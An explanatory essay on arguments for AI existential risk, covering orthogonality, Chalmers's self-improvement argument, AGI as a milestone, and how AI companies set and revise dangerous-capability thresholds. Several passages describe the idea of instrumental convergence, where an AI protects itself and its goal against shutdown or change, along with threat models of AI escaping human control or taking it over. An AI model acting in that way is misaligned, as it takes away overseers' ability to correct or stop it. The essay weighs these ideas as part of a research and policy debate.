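In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept steps 1 and 2 but deny that step 3 follows, because the first two use "intelligence" in different senses. Step 1 is about having more general intelligence, the kind people have. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest." Step 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is.

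The argument would work if both steps were true under a single meaning of intelligence, so Müller and Cannon tried each meaning in turn. If the word means general intelligence throughout, step 2 becomes doubtful. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and they sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A machine that far surpasses people in every domain should also be able to question and change its goals.

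If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Go programs already have more of it than anyone when the goal is winning at Go. They threaten nobody because they know nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to notice, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon quote Hofstadter's remark that intelligence can "jump out of the task which it is performing," an ability that Davis found missing in Deep Blue. They ask why a program that could step back far enough to think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

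They concede that highly capable instrumental AI could still do very great damage if people design it or use it badly. They claim only that nobody has yet given a sound argument from superintelligence to human extinction, and they add that they could be wrong.

### Whether a clever machine would change its goals

Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both steps need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent AI could consider whether its goal was the best one, but its only standard for comparing goals would be the goal it already had. If a paperclip-making AI wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead, it would work out which choice led to more paperclips, and it would nearly always keep its goal.

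Häggström, a mathematician, describes an exception in which an AI would change its own goal. A stronger AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-making AI adopted the goal of protecting ecosystems, and could offer a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would then rewrite its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

On this account, the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary separates considerations that affect whether a program wins at Go from those that don't. The off switch does affect winning, so a program that plans well will take it into account. The thought that bribery is dishonourable doesn't, so the program could understand it perfectly and ignore it.

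The objection could still succeed by appeal to moral truth, but only if three disputed claims all hold: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule this out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that all three claims hold, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if they don't. If a moral superintelligence would be safe, the overall risk falls only to 8%, and it might not be safe. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that pleasure is all that matters morally, in which case a moral machine might replace us with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do.

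Cannon also asked for criticism on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One commenter pointed out that people are generally intelligent, and that their goals have included Hitler's, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and nirvana. This is a strong reply, because Müller and Cannon's main evidence that intelligent agents revise their goals comes from people, and long reflection hasn't led people to the same goals. Another commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a mathematically defined agent that would be superintelligent and never change its goal, though it needs too much computation to build. Someone answered that AIXI doesn't count, because it can't reason about its goals at all.

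In the same discussion, Müller agreed that the argument may not need the claim that superintelligent AI would definitely escape human control, since a real chance of escape is enough for a risk.

The objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but step 2 supports less than people often assume. Bostrom claimed only that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible, not that harmful combinations are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if hostile AI were likely. The likelihood of harmful goals depends on how developers train AI systems, so no definition of intelligence can settle it.

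### Defining the capacity that matters

Years before this exchange, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers had each tried to state the argument so that it wouldn't depend on what intelligence really is. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) used the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." He avoided "rationality" because some philosophers think a rational agent must also have sensible preferences. In an example he took from Derek Parfit, a man doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly to get what he wants. Bostrom focused on this planning ability because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do.

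Bostrom used this definition to predict what he called instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it survives and nobody changes the goal. Agents with very different goals should therefore tend to protect both themselves and their goals.

Bostrom used more than one definition, though, since the broad one that Müller and Cannon found in step 1 comes from his later book. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, Stuart Armstrong suggested "efficiency" as a better term because "intelligence" has too many connotations, but he continued to use "intelligence".

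Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, measured intelligence entirely by behaviour. That sets aside the objections of Searle and Block, because a system whose outputs looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Chalmers then restated the argument without using intelligence at all. It needs some capacity, G, such that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. Programming ability is a plausible example. If people can build a system with δ times their own level of G, and each generation builds the next, then after n generations

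$$G(\mathrm{AI}_n) \ge \delta^n \, G(\mathrm{AI}_0),$$

where AI₀ stands for us. If δ is 1.1, G passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations.

People mostly care about capacities other than G, such as doing science or waging war, so Chalmers adds the assumption that these also grow when G grows far enough. His version survives Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that no single number measures intelligence, because each capacity can be quite narrow. The remaining disputes are factual, such as whether better programmers make better generals and whether returns diminish. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, G never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that neither Chalmers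 nor Bostrom gives enough support for the growth they assume.

### Danger without understanding

Some sceptics argue that AI can't be very dangerous because it doesn't really understand anything. (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who called language models stochastic parrots, did not draw this conclusion.) Whether the conclusion follows depends on what understanding is. If understanding makes no difference to what a system does, as in Searle's Chinese room, lacking it can't make the system any safer. If it is an ability that shows in performance, such as judging whether an idea is new, lacking it protects people from some risks but not others.

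| Risk | What the system has to do | Does poor understanding prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake images | Produce convincing words, voices or pictures | No |
| Errors in important work | Fail where people rely on it | No, it makes them more likely |
| Help with new kinds of weapon | Give sound advice on an unsolved problem | Partly, if it causes poor judgement |
| Taking control from people | Plan for a long time, predict people and recover from setbacks | Partly, for the same reason |

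In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that AI may already have dangerous capabilities without being AGI, because its abilities are so uneven. Scams and deepfakes are already increasing. Bengio wanted scientists to evaluate AI's dangerous capabilities carefully.

Sceptics have a better argument about new weapons and loss of control, which is that models lack an ability these risks require. The argument fails once models gain that ability, so sceptics who rely on it should name the ability and keep checking whether models have it. The main concern that depends on AI systems having an inner life is harm to the systems themselves.

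### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the arrival of AGI would change very little at first. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025, they contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious and whose effects were immediate. They argue that AGI has no clear threshold and that its effects will depend on how fast people put it to use. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work.

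Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. An AI might know enough to outperform medical researchers, but it couldn't do their job unless society let it run experiments on people. So they think the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter describes a state of the world, and that nobody could test a system against it in a laboratory. They expect business incentives, backed by regulation, to keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes.

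The declarations of AGI in September 2026 mostly support their claim that such announcements have no practical consequences. The exception had been the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, but the companies had dropped it by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong if AI systems can do AI research. Each generation could then speed up work on the next, and capabilities could jump while the rest of the economy is still adapting. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treats the automation of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It suggests that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of that research.

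Some of this speed-up has already happened. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. In a passage that Willison quotes from its June system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic says it limits how well Claude helps people build frontier language models because of recent models' ability to accelerate their own development.

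A factor of 1.9 isn't an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages of computing power, money and real-world data to limit progress even when AI does much of the research. On Chalmers's account, an explosion depends on whether each gain in ability leads to a proportionate gain in the next generation, which one estimate can't show. A series of estimates would be much more informative.

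The two sides agree about the label "AGI" more than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AGI could arrive long before or long after AI can keep improving itself. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level overall could start this self-improvement if it were good enough at building its successors. On either view, progress in automating research matters more than whether anyone has built AGI.

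### Named capabilities in place of intelligence

Leading AI companies' safety policies list specific capabilities and commit the company to precautions when a model has them. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with weapons that aren't novel. CB-2, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it, covers replacing the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. A model could reach either threshold without being generally intelligent.

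These thresholds have practical consequences, unlike a declaration of AGI. Anthropic released its June model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions in fields such as biology (Anthropic, 2026). When someone asks Fable 5 about virology or toxicology, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that biologists therefore can't yet use it for professional research.

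Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that Mythos 5.1, in September, and Mythos 5.2, in November, had not reached CB-2. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews such decisions, quotes part of the evidence for the November one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams used the model on one task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

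The model saved the teams a lot of time. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were, and it cited papers only superficially related to the problem.

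Anthropic's verdict therefore relies heavily on the models' poor judgement. MCNAIR found the same for Mythos 5.1, where most of the case depended on models failing to give expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in tests with people. This is a testable form of the sceptics' argument about understanding, and it counts as long as the weakness keeps showing up in tests.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2, but he complained that nobody knows what result would have counted as crossing it, and called such assessments "a function of vibes." He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance.

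Simple arithmetic shows why he may be right. Suppose a project needs five independent abilities, and a model has a 90% chance of managing each of four and a 10% chance of managing the fifth. Its chance of completing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. If a new model or a clever user raises the weak ability to 80%, that chance rises to about 52%. But the average score across the five abilities rises only from 74% to 88%, which looks like another modest improvement.

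Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones on biology benchmarks because their developers have added safeguards that block risky tasks.

### Thresholds and tests that companies rewrote

As models approach a threshold, companies often change the threshold or the way they test for it. One of Anthropic's thresholds was an AI that could fully automate the work of its entry-level remote researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic had a good reason to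 stop relying on saturated tests, but the survey depends on what staff think an entry-level researcher does, and they may expect more of one as models take over the routine work.

Anthropic changed the policy in the same month. Version 3.0 of the policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, and that stopping development on its own would achieve little if competitors continued. It also dropped its unconditional promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

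In 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion among the risks it would measure before releasing a model, and it later rated several models "medium", one level below the rating at which its policy would block release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list, saying that usage rules and investigations of misuse would handle the risk better. Critics objected that, unlike the old rule, these measures work mostly after a model is released.

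The companies may well be right on each point, but they write the rules, run most of the tests and decide when to revise both. Aguilera Briones argues that a safety standard is suspect if the firm it regulates wrote it, whatever its technical merits, and recommends asking who can certify and change it. Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to dispute a second decision about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had judged that the model didn't trigger one of its thresholds for autonomous AI, but Mowshowitz thought a company whose research was moving almost twice as fast should have concluded that it did.

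The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes a partial remedy. If a policy has only one threshold, at the point of serious danger, a company can cite any ability the model still lacks as a reason to say it hasn't crossed. The post recommends several earlier warning levels, with the results that trigger each one fixed in advance, so that a company would have to justify not responding. This would have answered Mowshowitz's question about which number matters. But someone has to choose the numbers before knowing which tests will still be useful, and Anthropic's tests for automated research had saturated before the company decided that any model had crossed the threshold.
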